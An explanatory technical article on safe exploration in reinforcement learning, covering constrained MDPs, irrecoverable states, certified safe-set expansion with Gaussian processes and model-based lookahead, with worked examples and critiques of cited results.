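# Safe exploration with a learned model of the environment, and what it costs compared with simple measures of state risk

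## What safe exploration is and how danger can be judged

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing damage. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number (the reward) and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. A bad trial in a video game loses a few points, but on a robot or in a power plant it can wreck equipment or hurt someone. At the start of training, the agent cannot distinguish harmful trials from harmless ones.

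*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five practical problems in preventing AI accidents. Its example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The usual exploration rules pick some actions at random or treat anything untried as promising, so nothing in them keeps the robot away from the outlet. It often takes very little knowledge to see which option is risky. For example, someone curious about tigers can buy a book about them instead of a tiger. Safe exploration methods differ in how much knowledge the agent needs and in what form.

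### A robot that learns to walk

In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) taught a 12 kg four-legged robot to walk with eight minutes of training on the robot itself. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, which its sensors measure as joint angles and velocities, the motion of the trunk and the direction of gravity. An *action* is a set of target angles for the twelve joints. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, here a neural network. The reward is high when the trunk moves forward at the desired speed, with deductions for turning, tilting and heavy use of the motors. Training adds random noise to the policy's actions, records what follows, and adjusts the network so that actions with better results become more likely.

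Without the noise, the robot would never discover a gait, but the noise is also dangerous. It makes the robot's early movements so jittery that Bohlinger and colleagues put a filter between the policy and the motors, partly to protect the robot. Every fall requires a person to step in and may break something.

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) report damage to a smaller robot that learns to walk in about an hour. Its foot tips wore down, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked, and a leg snapped during a learning run, possibly in part because of a missing screw. The team shortened the opening phase of purely random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly to protect the hardware.

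### The formal problem

Researchers usually write such a task as a Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R, d, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward, $d$ gives the probability of starting in each state, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total over $H$ steps:

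$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} R(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\big]$$

Falls enter this formula only through the reward, so a designer could subtract a penalty for each one. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) shows how this can fail, using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and is fined for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind that release, adds that nobody can work out the right penalty beforehand. If it is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

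The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two matters apart. It adds a cost function $C$, equal to 1 in states that count as failures and 0 elsewhere, and a limit $\beta$:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t C(s_t)\right] \le \beta$$

The designer now chooses an acceptable collision rate, and a common type of algorithm raises the fine until the agent meets it.

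The limit applies to an expected value under the policy that solves the problem, not to the policies the agent tries during training, so it gives only limited protection during exploration. If the limit allows one fall per hundred episodes, a finished policy can satisfy it exactly after a training run with thousands of falls.

### Safe while learning, or safe once it has learned

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety during deployment are different goals. Training may destroy several robots before it produces a policy that never falls, and a safe training run may still produce a policy that sometimes falls. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement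 learning*, observe that most theoretical guarantees for constrained problems hold only once the policy has converged, or only in expectation. Neither kind of guarantee is enough when a single violation (one entry into a failure state) can cause damage.

For this reason, Ray and colleagues want the measure of safe exploration to cover everything the agent did, not just separate test episodes. They propose the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. They admit that the average over a very long run can hide a bad beginning, and that a run that swings between safe and terrible behavior can score the same as a steady one. Many other researchers just count violations.

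The difference between the two goals can be enormous. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on three simulated walking robots. The final policies earned as much reward as PPO's or more, but PPO fell 21, 43 and 255 times as often while learning. Someone who looked only at the finished policies would have missed nearly all of that. (The comparison takes a working recovery controller as given, which is a lot to be given.)

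### States with no way back

Counting failures requires a list of what counts as one, and engineers can usually provide it. Examples are a robot's trunk touching the ground or a car hitting something. These are the *unsafe states*. Avoiding them one step at a time is not enough, because in some states failure has not happened yet but can no longer be avoided.

In 2008 Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, drew the distinctions that later work builds on. They worked at Siemens on the control of industrial plants. They called a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a safety threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens. It is *critical* if it can still be saved but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*. (The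 same paper introduced a learned "safety function" to estimate how dangerous an action is.)

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a concept similar to "supercritical" for systems without randomness. A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not itself unsafe but every possible sequence of actions from it reaches an unsafe state. In systems with randomness, Hans and colleagues' "supercritical" category is broader, because it also includes any state with a small risk that no policy can remove.

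Their own test problem, a simplified gas turbine, makes a good example. The state is the fuel level $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$ in the combustion chamber. At each step the controller raises the fuel by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or leaves it alone. The humming then becomes $2f$ times its old value (it cannot drop below $f/5$), so it grows whenever fuel is above one half. The reward is

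$$r = 4f^2 - \left(\frac{h - f/5}{5}\right)^2$$

and anything below −1 is fatal.

Take fuel at 0.95 and humming at 2. The reward there is about 3.5, close to the best this fuel level can give. Now let the controller take fright and cut the fuel at every step:

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 9.8 | −1.2 |

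The third step is fatal. Any other choice leaves more fuel in the chamber and more humming, and is also fatal by the third step. At fuel 0.95, the turbine counts as failing only when the humming passes about 11, but according to the formulas, full braking works only up to a humming of about 0.4. An agent that only kept away from the failure line would notice the danger far too late.

An engineer who can list the unsafe states usually cannot list the irrecoverable ones, because that requires knowing how the system responds to actions, as Thomas and colleagues point out. On real machines, the boundary between recoverable and irrecoverable states is also unclear. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise when a humanoid robot's fall has become unavoidable, so that a protective policy could take over. They could not precisely mark when imbalance turns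 into a fall, so they labelled the first two thirds of each recorded fall as safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling, and excluded the part in between from training.

### Ways to judge danger, from most machinery to least

An agent therefore needs to judge danger before a failure happens. The ways of doing this differ mainly in how much the agent has to learn about its surroundings, and so in how much data and computing they need and what assumptions they make.

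The most demanding option is a full dynamics model with a planner. The model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Its predictions can be fed back in to predict later states. The planner runs candidate action sequences through the model and rejects those that end in failure. If every sequence ends in failure, the state is irrecoverable according to the model. Thomas and colleagues see the main advantage as early warning, because once an engineer has defined a collision, the agent can predict one before it has ever had one. An agent without a model typically has to fail a few times first. However, prediction errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead.

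A one-step safety model predicts only whether the next action will break a constraint. Ray and colleagues cite 2018 work by Dalal and colleagues in which the agent replaces a proposed action with the closest one the model predicts to be safe. Such a model is far easier to learn than a full model of the environment, but it would not have helped in the turbine example if the constraint were the failure line. It would have allowed the first two steps and predicted a violation only at the third, when no action could prevent the failure.

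A learned failure probability lets the agent judge danger without predicting future states. The best-known version is a safety critic, which estimates the cost sum $J_C$ from the constrained problem, but starting from a given state and action. The agent learns this estimate from recorded experience, just as it learns to estimate future reward. The estimate can account for failures beyond the next step, because states that tend to come before failures acquire high values. To learn it, the agent needs to experience failures or have someone else's records of them.

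The simplest measure of danger is a hand-made distance, which involves no learning. Daneshmand and colleagues measure how far the robot is from standing upright. Amodei and colleagues describe a helicopter whose programmers override the learned policy whenever it flies too close to the ground. They think this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but is unlikely to be feasible for an agent that runs a power grid. Designers may also not know where to set the limit. A simple limit on humming would have kept the turbine perfectly safe, but only someone who already knew the dynamics would have set it at 0.4 instead of, say, 5.

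### What an agent does with the judgement

There are four main uses for a danger estimate, and nearly any of the estimates above can serve any of them.

The agent can *veto* actions whose estimated risk is too high and pick another. This reduces violations but tends to make the agent overly cautious. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) used simulated navigation tasks to test a method that filters actions through a safety critic. The method kept to the constraints better but did worse at the task.

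It can *penalise the reward*, so that the policy learns to avoid danger. Thomas and colleagues do this with trajectories that their dynamics model predicts.

It can *hand over* to a backup policy, a cautious controller that steers back to safety. On a real legged robot, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports no falls in 45 minutes of learning an energy-saving gait or in 29 minutes of learning to walk with the feet close together, and fewer than five in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs. A robot can still fall if the handover comes too late or the backup policy isn't good enough. On one of Daneshmand and colleagues' simulated robots, 8.7% of handovers ended in a fall.

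The agent can also *inform the policy* by adding the estimate to the state that the policy receives, and leave the rest to ordinary learning. Mani and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where an agent must cross an island without stepping into water. They gave one of two agents an extra input, the distance in grid steps to the nearest water. After early penalties, the agent without this input came to rate every cell as bad and ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. The agent with it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. Neither agent was forbidden any action. In this case, safety information increased exploration, whereas a veto tends to reduce it.

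How an agent estimates danger and how it uses that estimate are separate choices, so comparing a dynamics model used to penalise reward with a safety critic used to veto actions tests both choices at once.

García and Fernández's older classification divides methods into two groups. The first changes the optimisation criterion, for example by maximising the worst case or adding a constraint. The second changes the exploration process, either through outside knowledge such as a teacher's advice or through a risk measure that influences which actions the agent tries. Penalties belong to the first group, and vetoes and handovers belong to the second. Informing the policy fits neither group well, because it changes only the policy's input and formally leaves the objective and the choice of trials unchanged.

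## Expanding a set of states certified as safe

Under the strictest kind of veto, the agent starts in a small set of states that its designers know to be safe, and it enters a new state only when a statistical model shows, with a stated confidence, that the new state is safe too. These methods come with proofs that cover the training run as well as the finished policy. They require several assumptions, and the best-known versions also need a lot of computing.

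### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, allow only exploration policies that keep the agent able to return to its starting state, so their definition of safety doesn't need a list of failures. Most exploration algorithms with proven efficiency assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can undo every mistake. That assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't undo a crash.

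The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it works with a belief $b$, a probability distribution over possible transition functions $P$. Let $s_0$ be the home state and $T$ a random time at which someone recalls the agent. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is δ-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B]\,\Big] \ge \delta$$

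Here $S_T$ is the state at the moment of recall, and $B$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.98, the agent must get home after a recall 98% of the time, averaged over everything it does not know. It must use the same return policy for every $P$ in its belief, so an agent that knows one of two roads leads home, but not which, may still fail to get there.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every environment. Moldovan and Abbeel solve a stricter problem instead. They replace the many possible transition functions with their average $\bar P$, and add a correction (never positive) for what the average hides:

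$$\kappa(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_b\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s,a,s') - \bar P(s,a,s')\big)\big]$$

They prove that the corrected average never overstates the chance of getting home. The calculation first finds the best return policy and gives each state a value $v(s)$, a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there. It then finds the policy that explores most while keeping the expected value of $v$, again with corrections, at δ or above.

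Without the correction, the averaged model can overstate the agent's chance of getting home. Suppose the agent has stepped off a ledge. With probability 0.8 the ledge is low and every attempt to climb back succeeds, and with probability 0.2 it is too high and every attempt fails. The true chance of getting home is 0.8. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. The correction is −0.32, which gives $v = -0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v$, or $v = 0.6$. This bound is valid but pessimistic, since it puts the chance of being stranded at 0.4, twice the true value. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in one of their grid worlds.

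They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars for 15,000 steps and scored it by how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. It scored 7,680 at δ = 0.98 and 35,975 at δ = 0.70, so the constraint helped exploration by keeping the rover from getting stuck. Planning took about 1.6 seconds per step without the constraint and 5.9 seconds at δ = 0.98. At the slower rate, 15,000 steps take about a day of computing on 2012 hardware for a map of 5,000 cells.

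### A Gaussian process over an unknown safety function

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that a fixed list of safe states is inadequate when outcomes are random. An action with a 10% chance of destroying the agent may be tolerable once, but a policy that keeps choosing it will eventually destroy the agent. This objection does not apply when moves are deterministic. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) assume that moves are deterministic and that the designer already knows where each action leads. The unknown is a safety function $g(s)$, such as a measure of how passable the ground is, and a state is safe if $g(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$. Because the dynamics are already known, their algorithm, SafeMDP, does not learn a model of them.

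It estimates $g$ with a *Gaussian process*, a method that turns a few noisy measurements into an estimate of an unknown function everywhere, with an error margin at each point. The designer supplies a *kernel* $k(s,s')$, which expresses how closely the values at two states should resemble each other. Close to a measurement, the estimate follows the measurement and the margin is narrow. Far from all measurements, the estimate falls back on the prior assumption and the margin is wide. After $t$ measurements $\mathbf{y}$, the estimate and its variance are

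$$\mu_t(s) = \mathbf{k}(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma_t^2(s) = k(s,s) - \mathbf{k}(s)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(s)$$

where $\mathbf{k}(s)$ holds the kernel values between $s$ and the measured states, $\mathbf{K}$ holds those between the measured states themselves, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

SafeMDP repeats five steps:

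1. For each state, compute the interval $\mu_t(s) \pm c_t\,\sigma_t(s)$ and intersect it with the earlier intervals for that state, so that it never widens. Call the ends $l(s)$ and $u(s)$.
2. Certify a state $s$ if some state $s'$ already in the safe set satisfies $l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$. Here $d$ is distance and $L$ is the *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which $g$ can change with distance. This is the smoothness assumption.
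3. Keep only those certified states that the agent can reach in one step from the safe set and from which a path through certified states leads back.
4. List the *expanders*, the states in the set where an optimistic measurement, equal to $u(s)$, would certify something new.
5. Travel along the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval, and measure there.

The loop ends when no expander's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state it could safely reach, up to that accuracy.

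### One step on a line of five states

In this example, states 1 to 5 lie in a row, one metre apart. The threshold is $h = 0$, and $g$ changes by at most 1 per metre. The agent knows that state 1 is safe and measures $g$ as 2.0 there. The kernel is $\exp(-d^2/8)$, the noise variance is 0.01, and the interval extends two standard deviations each way.

| State | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst value by smoothness from state 1 |
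|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | 2.18 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 2.70 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 | 2.80 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.95 | −1.25 | 2.54 | −1.22 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 | 2.25 | −2.22 |

The last column gives the worst value at each state, which is the lower bound at state 1 minus the distance. It is above zero at state 2, so state 2 joins the set. State 3 is probably safe, with an estimate of 1.20, but its worst value is negative, so the agent stays out. States 1 and 2 are both expanders, and the agent goes to state 2 because it has the wider interval. If the agent measures 1.5 there, the lower bound at state 2 rises to 1.31 and the worst value at state 3 becomes 0.31, so state 3 also joins the set.

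Now suppose there is a drop between states 2 and 3, so the agent can step down to 3 but can leave it only towards 4. State 3 is still safe to stand on, but SafeMDP excludes it because the only way out is through state 4, which it has not certified.

On real Martian terrain, in an area of 120 by 70 metres, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 measurements without an unsafe action. A version without the return rule soon got stuck, and a version that ignored the safety threshold headed into a crater. But the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. In the proof, the squared interval width $c_t^2$ includes the term $300\,I_t\ln^3(t/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $I_t$ measures how much $t$ observations can reveal about $g$. For $\eta = 0.05$, the factor multiplying $I_t$ is already about 8,000 at the first measurement.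 Turchetta and colleagues set $c_t^2$ to 2 and left the Lipschitz constant out of the safety check, because the full version would be too cautious to be useful. At that width, the true value falls below the lower bound about 8% of the time, even if the Gaussian process is correct.

### The cube, and how to avoid it

To compute the estimate, a program has to invert, or in practice factorise, the matrix $\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I}$, which has one row and one column for each of the $t$ measurements. This takes roughly $t^3/3$ arithmetic operations. For 1,000 measurements, that is about 0.3 billion operations, or 0.03 seconds on a computer that does ten billion per second. For 10,000 measurements, it is a thousand times as many, about 330 billion, which take 33 seconds, and the matrix alone fills 800 megabytes instead of 8. A program can add one measurement to an existing factorisation in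 about $t^2$ operations, but the total over a run still grows as $t^3$. At the pace of Lupu and colleagues' small walking robot, with one measurement per step, a run would pass 10,000 measurements within about twenty minutes.

Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements that involves no matrix. They tested the method on a seven-jointed robot arm. Because the task was to tune a controller, the method could try any certified setting without travelling to it.

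Murali and colleagues applied the estimator to problems like SafeMDP's, where the agent has to walk. They store running sums for every cell of the map, and a new measurement changes only the sums of the cells around it, so the ten-thousandth measurement takes no more computation than the first. On a Martian map of 40 by 40 cells, exploration took 0.79 seconds, against 10.73 for a method based on Gaussian processes. But the faster estimator needs more measurements, and its error margin never shrinks below $L$ times the averaging radius, however much data arrives. The paper's main result, nearly three times as many certified states, is also hard to accept as printed, because it gives a total of 1,979 and the map has only 1,600 cells.

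Another approach keeps the Gaussian process but approximates it. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) builds the estimate from a set of trigonometric functions, with error bounds that hold everywhere. The size of the matrix depends on the number of functions, so if that number is fixed, the matrix doesn't grow with the amount of data. The planner picks trajectories that pass through the most uncertain regions while satisfying all the safety constraints.

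### Unknown moves: continuity and analogy

The methods above are of little use if the designer does not know where actions lead. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, by Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, removes that requirement and does not use a Gaussian process. It assumes only that similar actions in similar states have similar results, with known constants ($L_s$ for states and a second for actions) limiting how much the results can differ. Each recorded move therefore limits the possible results of an untried move.

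Suppose $L_s = 2$, every position between −3 and 3 is safe, and the agent is considering a jump from position 2.5. It once made the same jump from 2.0 and landed at 2.5. The new starting point is 0.5 away, so the new landing point is within 1.0 of 2.5, or between 1.5 and 3.5, which could be unsafe. The agent also once jumped from 2.4 and landed at 2.8, which puts the new landing point between 2.6 and 3.0. Both limits must hold, so the jump is certain to be safe if $L_s$ is right.

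The algorithm from Bıyık and colleagues relies on weaker assumptions, but they acknowledge that it needs more computation than one with a Gaussian process, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the dimension of the problem. Their two test problems are one-dimensional, with 101 and 139 sampled states. At 100 points per dimension, a six-dimensional problem would have a trillion states.

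*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) covers actions whose outcomes are random, with unknown probabilities. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a wire a few feet off the ground. The designer supplies a table of analogies, which gives the most that the outcome probabilities of any two state-action pairs can differ after the program matches corresponding next states. The agent practises the safe action and applies what it learns to the dangerous one.

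Randomness means this takes many tries, because the agent must know every state an action could lead to. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every nonzero transition probability is at least a known value $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 4%, an agent has to try an action about 170 times to bring the chance of missing a given possible outcome below one in a thousand. The agent can use analogies to make those tries where they do no harm. To save effort, the algorithm also certifies only states on a promising route to the goal.

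In a grid of islands and in a simple platform game, the algorithm reached no unsafe states. Three standard exploration methods, which also had the analogies, reached an average of 85 to 5,016 unsafe states in the grid and 83 to 768 in the game. But the proof needs an analogous safe action for every step of every return path that the agent might have to certify, and someone has to supply correct analogies in advance.

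### Counting transitions instead

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, list SafeMDP among approaches that are "either computationally expensive or require explicit, strong assumptions". Their own method does little more than count. For each state and action, the agent records how often each next state followed, starting from made-up initial counts that express prior knowledge (formally, a Dirichlet distribution). The counts give average transition probabilities $\bar p$, and from these follows the risk of entering an unsafe state within $n+1$ steps if the agent behaves as cautiously as it can after the first:

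$$\bar\rho^{\,n+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \bar p(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\min_{a'} \bar\rho^{\,n}(s',a')$$

with a risk of 1 for unsafe states. The counts also give an approximate variance $\bar V$ for the risk. The agent can then be confident, at level $C$, that the risk is no more than

$$\Phi = \bar\rho + \sqrt{\bar V\,\frac{C}{1-C}}$$

and it considers only actions whose $\Phi$ is below a limit. Suppose one neighbouring state is unsafe and accounts for 1 of 16 counts. The estimated risk is 6.25%, and at 90% confidence $\Phi$ is 24%. After 84 more tries without a slip into that state, the estimate is 1% and $\Phi$ is 4%.

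Mitta and colleagues tested this on a slippery bridge in a grid of 400 states, where the agent can see unsafe states up to two steps away. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, failed in 66% of episodes. With no prior knowledge and a risk limit of 33%, the new method failed in 11%. With a limit of 1%, the results depended heavily on the initial counts. Accurate counts led to 14.4 failures in 500 episodes, while counts that exaggerated the danger of slipping led to 0.5, because the agent kept one step further from the edge. With uninformative counts, no action near the edge met the limit, and in one such run the agent stood still until it slipped off.

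This guarantee is weaker than SafeMDP's, because when no action passes, the agent still takes the least risky one. The theorem that the risk estimate converges also requires the agent to visit every reachable state and action infinitely often, which a cautious agent avoids doing. Nothing learned in one state carries over to another, so the agent has to build up counts separately for each state. The method needs little computation because it gives up both the safety certificate and the generalisation across states that made the Gaussian process computationally demanding.

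### When an assumption is wrong

The proofs for SafeMDP and its relatives need a correct starting set, a correct smoothness constant and a correct description of the noise, but the algorithm checks none of these. In the five-state example, suppose $g$ can really fall by 2 per metre instead of 1. State 3 could then have a value of about −0.5, and the agent would enter it because the algorithm had wrongly certified it as safe. A constant that is too large doesn't cause this error, but it makes the set grow slowly or not at all. Murali and colleagues used the same constant for Martian terrain as for a randomly generated grid. On the Martian terrain, their method had no violations, while the Gaussian-process method they compared it with had one.

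The interval width is another weak point, because the theoretical value is usually too large to use and people pick a smaller one by hand. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes a "serious safety issue" in SafeOpt, the method for tuning controllers that SafeMDP extends. It proposes basing safety only on a known Lipschitz constant $L$ and a known maximum error $E$ for each measurement. The Gaussian process still decides where to measure next, so a badly chosen width wastes time but cannot cause a violation. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the rule to several constraints. With $E = 0.2$, a measurement of 2.0 at state 1 guarantees at least 2.0 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.8 at state 2, where 1 is the most the value can change between the two states. The safety check needs no matrix. The guarantee now depends on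 $L$ and $E$, but an engineer is more likely to know these from physics or a good simulator than to know the norm of a function under a kernel.

Even with correct assumptions, the set can grow only outwards from where it began. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires every plan to end in the safe set under all dynamics that fit the data, and acknowledges that it cannot reach safe behaviour on the far side of an unsafe region. The earlier *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts a controller setting if the upper bound on its safety meets the threshold, whereas SafeOpt uses the lower bound. This lets the search move between separate safe regions and handle many parameters, but it also allows some violations. The paper's proofs guarantee a chosen probability of safety at each step and a limit on total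 violation.

Other recent work relaxes the assumptions about movement. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows random moves, such as a rover skidding on sand, as long as the designer knows the probabilities. A state joins the safe set only if the agent can reach it and return without leaving safe states. They prove this for finite sets of states and use a looser version for continuous ones, including on a real robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats the dynamics themselves as uncertain and proves that the safe zone only grows as the agent refines its model, until neither can improve the other.

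For larger systems, many methods replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and estimate the error margin from how much the networks disagree, usually without a comparable proof. Set expansion is now also used with learned world models. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) replaces the usual separate expansion phase with bonus rewards, so the agent enlarges the set while it learns the task.

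## Looking a few steps ahead with a learned dynamics model

To avoid hitting a pedestrian, a driver only has to look ahead for as long as the car takes to stop. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second each second, that is 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps for a controller that acts ten times a second. Thomas and colleagues designed their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), on the assumption that many dangers can likewise be avoided by looking a short way ahead. If so, the agent needs a dynamics model that is accurate for a few steps and an engineer's list of unsafe states to check the predictions against. It doesn't need a certified map of safe states or a model that stays accurate for a whole episode.

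The theory assumes that there is a number $H^*$ such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches an unsafe state within $H^*$ steps. For the car, $H^*$ is 25. This assumption rules out slow disasters, such as an unstoppable leak that takes a day to empty a tank.

### The learning loop

SMBPO adds a safety penalty to MBPO, an algorithm that Janner and colleagues published in 2019. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces MBPO back to Sutton's Dyna of 1990, which already learned from real and imagined experience side by side. After a random policy has collected some initial data, SMBPO repeats these steps:

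1. Run the current policy for one episode on the real system and store every transition.
2. Refit an ensemble of neural networks to all the data so far. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution (a mean and a variance) for the next state and the reward.
3. Recalculate the penalty $C$ for unsafe states.
4. Pick stored states at random and let the policy take $H$ imagined steps from each. At every step, one network from the ensemble, chosen at random, supplies the next state.
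5. Train the policy and its value function on batches that are 10% real and 90% imagined. A trajectory that enters an unsafe state ends there with a large negative value.

Steps 4 and 5 run once for every real step in the episode. Thomas and colleagues tried $H = 5$ and $H = 10$, found 10 slightly better, and used it throughout.

The ensemble separates two kinds of uncertainty. The variance that each network outputs represents randomness in the system itself, such as the effect of a slippery floor. Disagreement between the networks indicates uncertainty due to limited data. The networks train on the same data but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so their predictions tend to agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little.

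The robot has no protection while the random policy collects the first data, and it can still fall under a partly trained policy. But later falls can happen in the model's predictions instead of in the environment. On four simulated robots, SMBPO had far fewer safety violations than the model-free methods it was compared with, for similar or better reward.

### How large the penalty must be

In the theory, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step. An action is *bad* if it leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state, and *good* otherwise. The penalty $C$ must be large enough that every bad action is worth less than every good one.

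After a bad action, the agent can collect the maximum reward for at most $H^*$ steps, which is worth $r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*})/(1-\gamma)$. It then pays $C$ at every step forever, which costs at least $C\gamma^{H^*}/(1-\gamma)$. Its total therefore cannot exceed

$$\frac{r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*}(r_{\max} + C)}{1-\gamma}$$

After a good action, the agent can stay safe forever, which is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ even if every step pays the minimum. Requiring the first total to be smaller than the second and solving for $C$ gives

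$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the numbers are:

| $H^*$ | Most reward before the failure | Smallest sufficient $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.106 |
| 25 | 22.2 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 1.73 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 151 |

A failure ten steps away needs only a small penalty, because the agent has little time to profit from recklessness and the penalty then lasts forever. As $H^*$ grows, the required penalty grows exponentially. (The proof's count is one step short. $H^*$ starts at the irrecoverable state, but the agent also earns a reward for the bad action that takes it there, so the exponent should be $H^*+1$. That raises 0.106 to 0.117 and 1.73 to 1.76.)

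The bound partly answers Ray and colleagues' objection to penalties, since anyone who knows $H^*$ and the range of rewards can calculate a large enough penalty beforehand. But $H^*$ is usually unknown, and SMBPO has to estimate the range of rewards from its data. When Thomas and colleagues instead fixed the penalty $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* avoids having to choose a penalty. In its imagined trajectories, a cautious policy takes over when the safety budget runs out, and the terminal reward matches what that policy would go on to receive.

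The derivation also assumes a system without randomness. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which an action is irrecoverable if even the best policy would then fail with probability $p$ or more, and in which such an action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The extension does not work as written. Its formula for $C$ divides by $q\gamma^H - p$, which is negative because, as they note, $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so no positive penalty meets the condition. The problem goes beyond the algebra, because the definition separates actions with nearly equal risk. If $p$ is 10%, an action that fails 9.9% of the time counts as safe and one that fails 10% of the time does not, and no penalty can reliably rank two such similar actions when the riskier one has a higher reward.

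### Worst case in the theorem, average in the program

So far the agent knew the true dynamics. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues let the prediction be a set of possible next states, $\hat T(s,a)$, and call the model *calibrated* if the set always contains the true one. The agent values each action as if the worst state in the set will follow:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

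where $\tilde r$ is the reward, with $-C$ in unsafe states. Repeating this calculation always converges to the same values. Because the true next state is among the candidates, $\underline{Q}$ never exceeds the true value.

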